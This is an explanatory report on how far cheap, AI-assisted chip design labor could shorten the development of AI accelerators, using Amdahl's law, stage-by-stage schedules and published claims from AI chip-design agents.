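# How much cheap chip design can speed up AI hardware

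## The stages between an idea for an AI chip and its use in a data center

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models. The best-known examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centers. Getting a new accelerator into use takes years, and much of the early work is design labor, which is the work that humans or AI do to specify, code, check and lay out a chip before it is manufactured. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. If design labor cost almost nothing, how much sooner would better AI hardware be in use?

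Some chip design work is already cheap. Designers assemble chips from a standard cell library, a catalog of small ready-made circuits. NVIDIA once needed eight engineers for 10 months to port its library to a new manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware reports that a single GPU now does the job overnight. That saves 80 engineer-months of labor, but it won't necessarily bring the next NVIDIA chip forward by 10 months, because other teams work on other parts at the same time and much of the waiting comes later, in factories. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, cautions that AI is not yet close to designing a processor by itself.

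Bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18–36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a technical report on an AI agent that designs processors. Most of that money is non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), which a company pays once, no matter how many chips it makes.

### From specification to tapeout

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the path from first plan to volume production into thirteen stages. It says that many of them overlap, and that engineers who find problems late have to return to earlier work.

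The first stage is architecture. Architects and product managers choose the workloads the chip should serve and set targets for performance, power and silicon area. They simulate different numbers of arithmetic units and different amounts of memory, then give the design teams a specification and a rough floor plan. They also start to reserve wafers, memory and packaging. All these decisions depend on a forecast of future workloads. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), Meta's account of its own accelerators, explains that the company's engineers design for projected workloads, which may have changed by the time the hardware reaches production, often two years later.

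Design engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), the code that describes a chip's logic and that software later turns into circuits. Only about 20–30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip is custom work, according to Wong and colleagues; the rest is older blocks and blocks licensed from suppliers such as Arm and Synopsys.

Verification means checking before manufacture that the design meets its specification. Verification engineers simulate the RTL with millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For selected properties, they use mathematical proof instead. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of project effort, and *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* calls it the longest stage. Much of the difficulty comes from the last tenth of the test cases, which cover rare situations and may take engineers weeks to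 write. Once the tests meet their coverage goals and no known serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL and passes it to the next stage.

In physical design, engineers use software to translate the RTL into logic gates, place the gates on the die and route the wires between them. They design for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 or N2. The foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, supplies a process design kit, a set of files that describes the node to the design software. The hard part is timing closure, which means getting every signal to arrive within its clock cycle. Fixing one path can break another. Timing closure can take months in a complex design, according to Janapa Reddi and Tschand's course material *Week 11 Part 1*.

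Signoff is the last set of required checks of timing, power and manufacturability. When the layout passes, the design company releases it to the foundry, a step called tapeout. Before tapeout, a change requires only labor and computing time.

### From tapeout to a working rack

The foundry needs a mask set, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the chip. Before anyone makes a plate, computers must adjust the patterns to offset optical distortion. NVIDIA estimates that this can take 30 million or more hours of processor time for a typical set, so faster computers can shorten part of this stage. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference accelerator, allows 2–3 months at a leading-edge node from data preparation to finished masks.

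Wafers then pass through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues say this takes 3–4 months, though elsewhere in the same article they give 8–12 weeks from tapeout to first silicon. The 3–4 month figure fits a leading-edge accelerator better. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. A customer can save several weeks by paying for a "hot lot", a batch that the factory processes ahead of others.

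Finished wafers go to packaging and testing. An accelerator usually needs advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins several chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) closely in one package. Each HBM stack consists of memory chips piled on one another and sits beside the accelerator. Testing identifies which chips work, and the share of manufactured chips that do is called the yield.

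The first packaged chips go back to the design company for bring-up, in which engineers power on, test and debug them. Wang distinguishes three jobs that people often treat as one: finding out whether the design works, screening each manufactured unit for defects, and testing whether units will last. Cheap labor could speed up fault diagnosis, but it cannot shorten the time a chip must spend under heat and load. According to Wong and colleagues, such stress tests take 72–168 hours on average, and up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for aerospace and automotive parts.

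If bring-up exposes a fault that firmware cannot work around, the company needs a respin, which is a corrected version of the chip made with new masks and another pass through the factory. Engineers call each version a stepping and label the original A0. An A1 stepping usually changes a few wiring layers, while a B0 stepping requires engineers to repeat design and verification and normally needs a full mask set. First-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version is good enough for production, is uncommon for complex chips.

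Once a version of the chip is qualified, the foundry ramps up production, and engineers at the foundry and the chip company work to raise the yield. The production wafers spend as long in the factory as the test wafers did, but the chip company can get them sooner if it takes the risk of ordering them before validation ends.

System builders then mount the accelerators on boards and assemble racks with processors, networking, power and cooling. A rack of Meta's MTIA 400 holds 72 accelerators that work as one unit. The rack is a separate hardware project, and Meta takes its data-center hardware through seven phases, including concept, design and engineering validation (Meta, 2025). A company can avoid repeating much of this work by reusing designs. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share one chassis, rack and network design, so each new chip fits where the previous one did.

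Software work runs alongside nearly all of these stages. Programmers write firmware, drivers, compilers and the optimized routines that AI models call. Before the chip is made, they load the RTL onto arrays of reprogrammable chips and run their code there, about 1,000 times faster than in ordinary simulation. This early work seems to save time. *Maia 200* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of its accelerator, claims that AI models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged part, and that the first rack followed in less than half the time of comparable programs. Microsoft doesn't say how many months this took or which programs it used for comparison. Deployment follows when the data-center operator trusts the racks with real work.

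### How long the stages take

Companies seldom publish how long each stage takes. The ranges below for masks and wafers come from published figures. Entries marked "estimate" are rough judgments about a leading-edge accelerator, and a particular project may fall well outside them.

| Stage | What fills the time | Typical months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and specification | Labor, some computation | 3–6 | Estimate |
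| RTL | Labor | 4–9 | Estimate |
| Verification | Labor and computation | 6–12, overlapping RTL and physical design | Estimate |
| Physical design | Computation and labor | 4–9, overlapping verification | Estimate |
| Signoff and tapeout | Computation and labor | 1–2 | Estimate |
| Masks | Computation, then physical processing | 2–3 | *ZettaLith* |
| Wafer fabrication | Physical processing and queues | 3–5 | Wong and colleagues; Wang |
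| Packaging and test | Physical processing and queues | 1–2 | Estimate |
| Bring-up and qualification | Labor and test time | 2–6 | Estimate |
| Respin, if needed | Labor, then physical processing and queues | 6–10 more with a full mask set, plus the time to find and fix the fault | Sum of masks, wafers and packaging |
| Production ramp | Physical processing and queues | 3–6 | Estimate |
| Rack integration and deployment | Labor, physical assembly and queues | 1–3, overlapping the ramp | Estimate |
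| Software | Labor and computation | 12 or more, in parallel | Estimate |

Allowing for overlap between stages and assuming no respin, the work takes roughly 12–24 months before tapeout, 6–10 months from tapeout to the first packaged chips, and 6–12 months from there to racks in volume. The total is two to nearly four years. *Design Conductor* gives a shorter 18–36 months, but it counts only until the chip reaches the market, which can happen before racks are plentiful. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18–24 months as typical for the stages before tapeout, which is in the upper half of the range here. OpenAI claims to have completed those stages in nine months for its Jalapeño chip, which would be an industry record if true, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

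If design took no time, the other stages would still take 12–22 months by these estimates. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* found that design firms could probably further speed up the steps from tapeout to mass production by spending more than is now economically viable.

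Cheap labor would not remove all the time before tapeout either. Simulation and layout tools need processors and software licenses, and Wang points out that an AI agent can produce more candidate designs than the available tools and engineers can check. Designs then wait for time on the computing cluster instead of for an engineer.

### Who does the work

Few accelerator companies own a leading-edge factory. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta design chips and pay others to make them. Some also buy part of the design work. According to StorageReview, Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom, and TSMC fabricates them. The design company decides what to build, pays most of the one-time engineering cost (NRE) and loses sales if the chip is late.

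Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate electronic design automation (EDA), the software for simulation, layout and signoff. They depend on the foundry because their tools must handle its design rules before customers can use a new node. The foundry develops the node, issues the design kit and processes the wafers. TSMC also does advanced packaging, so one company can control the queue for wafers and then the queue for packaging.

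Memory makers design and manufacture HBM on their own schedules, which a chip designer can influence but not set. This helps explain why NVIDIA announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix on next-generation memory in August 2026. Server manufacturers and system integrators assemble packaged accelerators into racks, and cloud companies install and run them. The chip designer writes most of the software. NVIDIA states in its fiscal 2026 annual report that more than half of its engineers work on software.

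Cheap design labor therefore helps the chip designer and its design partners most directly. It could also help foundry, memory and server engineers with their own design tasks. But a design company that finishes early still has to wait for a factory slot, and capacity shortages can lengthen that wait.

### Three meanings of faster progress

"Faster hardware progress" can mean a shorter lead time, a shorter cadence or more improvement per generation. Lead time is the time one chip project takes from start to deployment. Cadence is the time between successive chip generations, and it can be much shorter than the lead time because a company starts new projects before the old ones end.

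Meta says that taking a chip from design to production often takes two years, but that it can ship a new chip about every six months, which would require about four projects under way at once. That pace is still partly a plan, because only one of the four chips Meta announced in March 2026, MTIA 300, was then in production. Google has a longer record. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a defense of Google's AI layout method, lists TPU tapeouts in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, about 13 months apart. The last of these chips was still Google's newest public TPU in November 2024, 25 months after its tapeout.

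The industry already releases new AI chips more often than it used to. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), a marketing publication, describes a move from release cycles of 18–24 months to 12 months, and Meta (2026) puts the usual interval between releases at one to two years.

Improvement per generation is how much better each chip is than its predecessor. Meta reports a 4.5-fold rise in memory bandwidth and a 25-fold rise in arithmetic speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. The arithmetic figure overstates the gain on identical work because it compares an 8-bit format on the old chip with a 4-bit format on the new one. Such gains come from newer memory and newer process nodes as well as design labor.

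The yearly rate of hardware improvement depends on how much better each generation is and how often a new one arrives. If each generation is *g* times better than the last and a new one arrives every *C* months, hardware improves by a factor of *g*^(12/*C*) a year. With a doubling every 24 months, the yearly factor is 1.41. If generations arrive every 12 months and each still doubles performance, the factor rises to 2. But if each generation is only 1.41 times better because designers had half as long to find improvements, the yearly factor stays at 1.41 and buyers get the same progress in smaller steps.

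The formula does not include lead time. Cutting lead time from 36 months to 27 brings every later generation forward by nine months, a one-time gain that leaves the yearly rate unchanged. Cheap design labor could raise the rate without shortening any project if a company used it to run more projects at once or explore more designs for each chip. More projects would need more masks, wafers and test time. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the successor to the earlier report, estimates that one N2 mask set costs more than $30 million.

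A shorter lead time can still indirectly make each generation a bigger improvement. Architects who commit to a specification 18 months before deployment, instead of 36, have to guess less about which models the chip will run.

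## Calculating how much cheap design labor shortens the schedule

Amdahl's law has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the whole project takes time *T*. Let *f* be the fraction of *T* that goes to the accelerated work, and let *s* be how many times faster that work becomes. The accelerated part then takes *fT*/*s* instead of *fT*, while the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels *T* and leaves the overall speed-up *S*:

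*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks toward zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Wang gives the example of a project that spends 20% of its time on generating the design. Making that work 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.235 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast raises this only to 1.25. Most of the gain comes from the first fourfold acceleration, which makes the project 1.18 times as fast.

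The time saved is 1 − 1/*S*, so a project that runs 1.25 times faster finishes in 20% less time, not 25% less.

### A 44-month example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company spends 6 months on architecture, 18 from the first RTL to tapeout, 5 from tapeout to first silicon, 4 on bring-up, 5 on one respin and 6 on the production ramp. The stages run one after another and take 44 months in total.

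| What changes | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 1.0 |
| RTL to tapeout takes half as long | 35 | 1.26 |
| All design work is ten times faster | 22.4 | 1.96 |
| Design takes no time | 20 | 2.2 |
| Design takes no time and the chip needs no respin | 15 | 2.9 |

Design here means architecture plus everything from RTL to tapeout. It takes 24 of the 44 months, so *f* is 0.55 and faster design can speed up the whole project by at most 2.2 times. Going from tenfold acceleration to instant design saves only another 2.4 months, which brings the project down to 20 months. Avoiding the respin matters more as design gets faster, since it speeds up the original project by 1.13 times and the 20-month project by 1.33 times.

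The example treats the respin as certain. Most complex chips need at least one, but better verification might prevent it. Wang calculates expected delivery time by taking the time for a clean first pass and adding the delay from each possible setback multiplied by its probability. In this example that is 39 + 5*p* months, where *p* is the probability of a respin. An extra month of verification shortens the expected schedule if it lowers *p* by more than 20 percentage points.

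Five months is optimistic for a respin that needs a full mask set. If the respin took ten months, the project would last 49 months. Removing design time would then make it 1.96 times faster, and avoiding the respin as well would make it 3.3 times faster.

The result also depends on which stage the schedule ends with. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that a chip takes roughly 18 months from the decision to build it to the handover to TSMC, which then needs four months to make it. Those figures give a ceiling of 5.5, more than twice the ceiling in the example, because they leave out bring-up, respins and the production ramp. A forecast of when chips will be available in volume has to include those stages.

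### Wang's scenarios for the next few years

Wang's November 2026 paper extends Amdahl's law to several stages that speed up by different amounts. It covers roughly 2027–2031, and its schedule ends with a qualified die, meaning one that has passed its tests after manufacture. The table gives each stage's assumed share of the original schedule and its assumed speed-up in three scenarios.

| Stage | Share of time | Conservative | Central | Stretch |
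|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.30 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Characterization and qualification | 10% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| **Whole project** | 100% | **1.16** | **1.47** | **2.00** |

To get each result, Wang divides each stage's share of the original project time by that stage's speed-up, adds up the results, and then adds 3% of the original time for documenting and approving AI-made changes. In the central scenario the total is 0.68, so the project takes 32% less time, which makes it 1.47 times as fast. A 36-month project would take about 24.5 months. The central scenario gives a speed-up of 1.83 for a reusable design block that never goes to a factory.

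Verification accounts for half of the time saved in the central scenario, even though Wang assumes that RTL work speeds up twice as much as verification, because verification takes up more of the schedule. An error in the verification estimate therefore affects half of the savings, even if the estimate for RTL coding is right.

None of these inputs comes from measured projects. Wang calls them hypothetical and warns that the time shares are not industry medians. The work is a perspective paper by one independent researcher, who discloses that generative AI helped draft it and that its content and references still need verification. The paper is useful for organizing the calculation, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

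If the first three stages in Wang's model took no time and nothing else changed, the project would run 3.3 times faster. The 44-month example gives a similar maximum, 3.7, if we measure only through bring-up and assume no respin. This agreement shows only that the two sets of assumptions are alike. Counting the respin and the production ramp gives the lower figure of 2.2.

### Calendar time and the critical path

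Both calculations assume that each stage starts when the previous one ends. In real projects, stages overlap, and the delivery date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must finish before the next can start.

Suppose verification runs from month 0 to month 12. Physical design can't start until month 4 and takes nine months, so it ends at month 13. Together they take 21 months of work, but because they overlap, the company can tape out at month 13. If AI made verification instant, tapeout would still come at month 13. If AI instead halved the time for physical design, that work would end at month 8.5, but verification would still run until month 12, so the company would save only one month. Halving both would save four and a half months.

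The critical path may also run through another chip. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Rubin platform as six new chips, including a processor, a GPU and network switches, so a complete system has to wait for the slowest of them. Tasks with slack can also become critical when the schedule shrinks. Software development takes 12 months or more in parallel with the hardware work, which fits easily into a 44-month project but leaves little slack in a 15-month one.

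Published estimates of engineering effort are a poor substitute for *f*. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), verification may take 80% of design effort, and *Design Conductor* says people often put it at more than half of total spending. If *f* were 0.8, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 5x. But 100 verification engineers working for a year put in 1,200 engineer-months of effort in 12 calendar months. If all 12 months lie on the critical path of the 44-month project, *f* is 0.27 and the cap is 1.38x, so cheap labor saves mostly money rather than time.

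A task's share of computer time can likewise differ from its share of the schedule. In *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026), an AI agent added three sets of instructions to an open-source processor core. Simulations that compared the new RTL with a reference model used 50–66% of the total machine time, and generating tests used another quarter to a third. But the simulations ran on many machines at once, while the language model ran on one, so the simulations probably took a smaller share of the schedule than of the machine time.

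### When the other stages change

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the project takes the same amount of time, but faster design can make other stages longer. The NSF workshop report warns that verification effort grows relative to design effort as AI generates designs more quickly. Cui and colleagues found that the time it takes to evaluate candidates limits how many designs an AI search can explore. One of the simulators they discuss took days to run a billion instructions of a single test program on a four-core processor.

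Under Wang's capacity limit, work must arrive more slowly than the available machines can complete it. If a company can run 50 simulations at once, day and night, and each candidate design needs 20 hours of simulation, it can check 420 candidates a week. If its AI agents produce 1,000 a week, a test that takes less computation has to reject at least 58% of them first, or the backlog will keep growing. Buying more machines and software licenses would help, but the company would then be paying for computation instead of labor.

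The physical stages can also get longer or shorter. Dean told Patel that fabrication at the leading edge is getting slower because newer chips have more metal layers. If design took no time in the 44-month example but factory delays added four months, the speed-up would fall from 2.2 to 1.8. Dean also thinks engineers could shorten deployment by designing the hardware so that finished chips plug straight into an existing system.

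### Overlapping generations

NVIDIA says it releases a new generation of AI chips every year. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, the company also says it began developing Rubin three years before announcing it in January 2026. If each generation takes three years and a new one comes out every year, about three generations are in development at once.

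Amdahl's law can understate how much cheap design labor increases cadence, the rate at which a company tapes out chips. Suppose a company has two design teams that each spend 24 months on a chip and start 12 months apart, so it tapes out one chip a year. If AI halves design time, each team can finish a chip every 12 months, and the company can tape out one every six months. The cadence doubles, but the lead time in the 44-month example falls only to 32 months, a speed-up of 1.4.

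The company could reach the same cadence without AI by hiring two more teams. If a rich chip company has not done so, either good engineers are too scarce or something other than design labor limits the pace. Mask costs, factory capacity and customers' willingness to install new systems are plausible limits. Cheap design labor would remove the shortage of engineers but not the other limits.

### Using the saved time to make a better chip

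The calculations so far measure only how soon a chip arrives. A company could instead keep its delivery date and use the saved months to explore more designs, or start later, when it knows more about what customers need. A better chip can be worth more than an earlier one, which is the best argument against a pessimistic reading of Amdahl's law.

In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026), of NVIDIA Research, estimates that a well-funded company seriously considers 50–100 structurally different designs per generation. The paper proposes automated systems that would evaluate thousands a week, and suggests they could cut architectural design from more than ten months to less than ten weeks. But even removing the entire six-month architecture stage from the 44-month example would make the project only 1.16 times faster, so the case for these systems is mainly that they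 could find better designs.

The paper's main example of a missed design concerns inference, the running of a trained AI model. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, and arithmetic speed is the main limit. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece, and the main limit is how fast data can move from memory. Chip companies kept selling one design for both phases, although Sankaralingam cites work in which using different hardware for each could deliver 1.8–2.5 times the throughput. If hardware performance normally doubles every 24 months, that gain equals 20–32 months of progress. By comparison, removing all design time from the 44-month example saves 24 months.

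Faster design might not have led companies to this idea sooner. According to Sankaralingam, academic researchers lacked data from working systems, while companies had the data but faced long design cycles and wanted to sell a single product. Cheap design labor would help shorten those cycles, but it wouldn't give academics the data or by itself change what companies want to sell.

Sankaralingam also tested an AI system on problems from published papers after removing the known solutions. It produced workable mechanisms in 95% of 165 runs. But the researchers gave the system its problems, whereas the obstacle with prefill and decode was that architects had not asked the question. The papers may also have been in the language models' training data, which would have made the test easier.

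### The value of a later specification

Starting a design later helps because architects have to forecast less. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) puts the time to design, make and install a machine-learning chip at 18–24 months. The chip then has to stay useful for at least three years to pay for itself, so its architects must predict what AI models will need two to five years ahead. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that machine-learning algorithms often change within weeks or months, and recommends flexible hardware that can run many kinds of algorithm, even if it is somewhat less efficient. Architects who set the specification later would need less of this flexibility.

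Sankaralingam's remedy for poor forecasts is "faster reaction" rather than "better prophecy". Dean hopes that architects could look six to nine months ahead instead of two to two and a half years. Cheap design alone would not achieve this, because the 44-month example still takes 15 months with design time and the respin removed.

Even a smaller time saving can let a company fix a chip's specification later without delaying production. Suppose a company wants a new inference chip in volume production by January 2030. On the 44-month schedule, it starts work in May 2026 and fixes the specification in November 2026. If RTL to tapeout takes nine months instead of 18, the company can start in February 2027, fix the specification in August 2027 and still meet the January 2030 date.

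Suppose that in November 2026 the company's models spend 80% of their running time on arithmetic and 20% on moving data from memory. The architects can double either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Amdahl's law implies that doubling arithmetic speed would make the models run 1.67 times faster, while doubling bandwidth would make them run only 1.11 times faster, so the architects choose arithmetic.

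By August 2027, new models have reversed the proportions, which stay reversed until 2030. The chip with the earlier specification runs these models only 1.11 times as fast as its predecessor, while a chip with the later specification runs them 1.67 times as fast. Waiting nine months has therefore made the new chip 1.5 times as fast on these models. If the company had instead used the nine months to ship the earlier design sooner, it would have gained a factor of about 1.3, again assuming that hardware performance doubles every 24 months.

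Waiting is better in this example because the workload changed between the two specification dates. If the workload had stayed the same, specifying the chip later would have brought no benefit. If it had changed in 2028 instead, neither chip would have suited the new workload.

Meta's accelerators made a shift of this kind. Meta first optimized MTIA 300 for ranking and recommendation, its main workload before generative AI took off. To speed up decode, it gave MTIA 450, due in early 2027, twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400. Meta attributes its quick changes to chiplets, small dies that it can upgrade separately in months rather than years. A company can therefore postpone some decisions by reusing parts, even if design labor stays expensive.

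Other decisions are harder to postpone. For example, if a company decides late in the design to add more bandwidth instead of more arithmetic, it may need HBM that it has not reserved.

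## Design and verification before tapeout

In the 44-month example, the work from the first RTL to tapeout takes 18 months. Engineers spend part of that time writing, debugging and making decisions, and part of it waiting for computers to finish a simulation or a layout. AI agents can shorten the first part directly. To shorten the waiting, a company has to buy more or faster machines, use better tools or run fewer jobs.

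### Engineer time and machine time

Zalcberg's *AI tools* says a simulation run may take all night, and synthesis, the translation of RTL into logic gates, may take half a day. The other durations in this table are rough estimates for a large chip. A testbench is the program that feeds inputs to a simulated chip and checks the outputs.

| Work | What engineers do | What computers do |
|---|---|---|
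| Writing RTL | Choose a structure and code it, over weeks or months | Check the code in minutes |
| Building testbenches | Write a reference model, test inputs and checks, over weeks or months | Very little |
| Simulation | Choose the tests | Run them, often overnight |
| Debugging | Trace each failure to its cause, in hours to weeks | Rerun the failing test |
| Formal proof | Write down the properties to prove | Search for a counterexample for minutes to days, sometimes without finishing |
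| Emulation | Adapt the design to the emulator | Compile the design for hours, then run it much faster than a simulator can |
| Physical layout | Plan the layout and write scripts for the tools | Synthesize in about half a day, then place and route for days |
| Timing closure | Read timing reports and change the RTL or the tool settings | Repeat the layout after each round of changes |

Siemens (2011) reported that verification engineers spent most of their time debugging, and that the amount varied so much between projects that managers had trouble planning for it. *Design Conductor* gives an example of debugging by an agent that the company Verkor built. The agent compared its new processor with Spike, a program that imitates a correct processor of the same type. The new processor wrote a value to the wrong register. The agent extracted a record of 403 signals and traced the fault to a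 jump. The error occurred because the processor had already started the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it.

Suppose an engineer takes three days to find and fix a bug, and the tests then run for 12 hours, so each round takes 84 hours. An agent that did the engineer's part in one hour would cut the round to 13 hours, making it 6.5 times faster. In timing closure, the layout tools may take up most of the round. If an engineer takes one day to choose a fix and the tools take three days to apply it, an agent that chose the fix in one hour would cut the round from 96 hours to 73, making it only 1.3 times faster.

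### How slowly a large chip simulates

The circuits in a chip all work at the same time, but a software simulator has to calculate their signals largely one after another. As a rough estimate, it simulates 10–1,000 clock cycles of a complete accelerator per second. A chip running at 1.5 GHz goes through 1.5 billion cycles per second, so simulating one second of its operation takes at least 17 days.

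An emulator is a large machine that imitates the chip in special hardware. It runs at very roughly a million cycles per second, which would cut the 17 days to 25 minutes. Engineers can also use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the reprogrammable chips on which programmers test early software. FPGAs are cheaper than emulators, but a complete accelerator may need many of them, and engineers can see less of what happens inside the design.

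Cui and colleagues used FPGAs to run a test suite of 25.5 trillion instructions on their modified processor core. They could run the suite's programs on 12 FPGAs in parallel. A software simulator running 10,000 instructions a second would have needed about 80 years to complete the suite.

Designers without enough of this hardware have to test less. Verkor's newer agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses and processes a language model's working memory. According to *Design Conductor 2.0*, the agent had too few simulation servers to test VerTQ on more than 64 tokens (word fragments) of context. Verkor suggests that an emulator or a server farm would allow tests with 32,000 tokens.

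Making tests run a thousand times faster speeds up verification as a whole by less than that. Synopsys' *Skymizer Reduces Verification Cycles for AI Accelerator IP Development by 33%* credits the company's FPGA system with shortening a customer's verification by a third, which would make verification 1.5 times as fast. This is a vendor's claim, but a modest gain is plausible because engineers still have to write tests and find the causes of failures.

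Architects can also save machine time by simulating a simplified model instead of the RTL. Cui and colleagues had an agent adjust such a model over 202 rounds, which took 10.5 days. The model's cycle counts came within 3% of the real design's on the test programs the agent could use and within 7% on programs it had not seen. Part of the match was artificial, since the agent had tuned one setting to fit a single test program. A model like this can help architects compare ideas, but they still need the RTL for the final checks.

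### Layout, timing closure and TSMC's AI Design Kit

RTL that passes every simulation may still miss its targets after layout. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes a hypothetical design that should run at 1 GHz on 15 watts but reaches only 800 MHz on 20 watts, because of wire delays and other physical effects. Engineers may then have to change the RTL, verify it again and repeat the layout, which can take weeks or months.

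Agents can do some of this work. Cui and colleagues gave one the timing reports for a processor core and asked it to shorten the slowest paths. It raised the clock speed from 47 to 95 MHz in less than five days, for $202 in model fees, though the core did about 3% less work per cycle. The researchers used an open 130-nanometer process, which is decades behind the leading edge. When they synthesized the same versions for a commercial 16-nanometer process, only the agent's first change helped. The agent had no feedback from that process because the researchers could not share its confidential data with a public AI model.

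TSMC plans to give agents some of this information. At its 2026 European workshop in Munich, it presented an AI Design Kit containing details such as wire spacing, cell heights and layout guidelines. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026), an agent with the kit can turn a short prompt into placement and routing scripts that engineers could spend weeks preparing. Other agents then work around the clock, reading the tools' output and adjusting the settings for the next run. The kit will first support A14, an upcoming process node, and mainly covers physical layout. TSMC has not disclosed a release date or any measured reduction in development time.

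Meanwhile, layout is getting harder. Each node has design rules that limit the shapes and spacings a designer may use. Compared with TSMC's N5 family, N3P has 2.3 times as many rules, N2P 3.1 times and A14 3.6 times. A14 also has 4.6 times as many standard cells. Software checks the rules automatically, so layout doesn't take 3.6 times as long, but some of the gain from AI will only offset the added work. Some TSMC customers nevertheless want to cut their development cycles from 18 months to 12.

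### What AI agents have designed so far

The next table lists the main claims. The Redwood and Cadence entries come from *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, and the Synopsys entry comes from *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, both from Tom's Hardware.

| System | Started from | Ended with | Claimed result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor (March 2026) | 219-word specification | Layout of a small processor core | 12 hours | None |
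| Design Conductor 2.0 (May 2026) | Short brief, a published algorithm and its software | VerTQ accelerator fitted to an FPGA | 80 hours | None |
| Architect Labs' Redwood (August 2026) | Specification by two human architects | Accelerator running on an FPGA | Under two weeks | None |
| Cognichip | Customer's 55-page specification | Verified RTL | 10 days with one engineer | About 20 weeks for a full front-end team |
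| Synopsys DSO.ai | Existing design | Optimized layout | More than three times the productivity | Not stated |
| Cadence's AI tools | Existing design | Hundreds of finished designs | No speed-up given | None |

Companies have manufactured chips laid out with DSO.ai, which Synopsys says contributed to more than 100 production tapeouts. Verkor and Architect Labs report no manufactured chips. Verkor's first agent designed its processor using a research kit that imitates a 7-nanometer process, and the design reached 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz. The processor core is 70 micrometers on a side, so more than 100,000 would fit in the area of a large accelerator. VerTQ is larger, at an estimated 5.7 square millimeters in a 16-nanometer process, but would still take up less than 1% of that area.

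Verkor also tested its first agent on the code of a much more complex processor and claims the agent fixed functional and timing problems just as well. Verkor published no measurements from that test, and it warns that experienced architects still have to guide the agent. In one case, the agent assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster, which is wrong because RTL describes hardware that works in parallel.

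Redwood's logic works at least well enough to run AI models with more than a billion parameters. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the FPGA version runs at 250 MHz and that the comparison with NVIDIA's chip is based on a projection. Architect Labs estimates that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometer process would have 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's chip and use about 47% less power. To check that estimate, the company would still have to complete the layout and timing closure for that process.

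Cognichip's result implies a 14-fold speedup in calendar time, but the company has not disclosed how complex the design was. The 20-week figure is its own estimate of how long conventional methods would take, and the work stopped before layout. Its software is meant to catch problems early by predicting speed and power from the RTL. Cognichip claims these predictions differ by about 10% from estimates made at an early stage of layout, before routing adds the real wires.

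Some smaller gains are easier to judge. The chip design researcher Igor Markov told Tom's Hardware that converting an informal description of a chip's power wiring into a formal one used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours. Engineers still have to check the result.

### Why verification shrinks more slowly than coding

Cui and colleagues conclude that as agents produce first versions faster, evaluating and verifying them takes up most of the time. In their experiment, each set of new processor instructions cost $5 to $46 in model fees. They tested the two larger sets on a cluster of 28 machines with 1,024 processor cores. They found that running tests in parallel helped, but they also expect to need faster simulators, shorter tests and quicker verification methods.

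One reason is that the specification may be wrong or incomplete. When Verkor left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, its first agent sometimes designed a much slower processor that still met every written requirement. Cui and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used agents to repair a hardware compiler. One agent judged that a bug had a single clear solution and another fixed it, but the two had different solutions in mind. Someone who knows the purpose of the design has to settle such questions.

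Engineers also can't test every case. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take almost 600 years. Design Conductor 2.0 tested such an adder with 918,000 inputs, about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs. Most of the effort went into this testing, and designing the adder took three-quarters as long as the first agent had taken to design the whole processor. A complete chip is even harder to test because its behavior also depends on what it did earlier.

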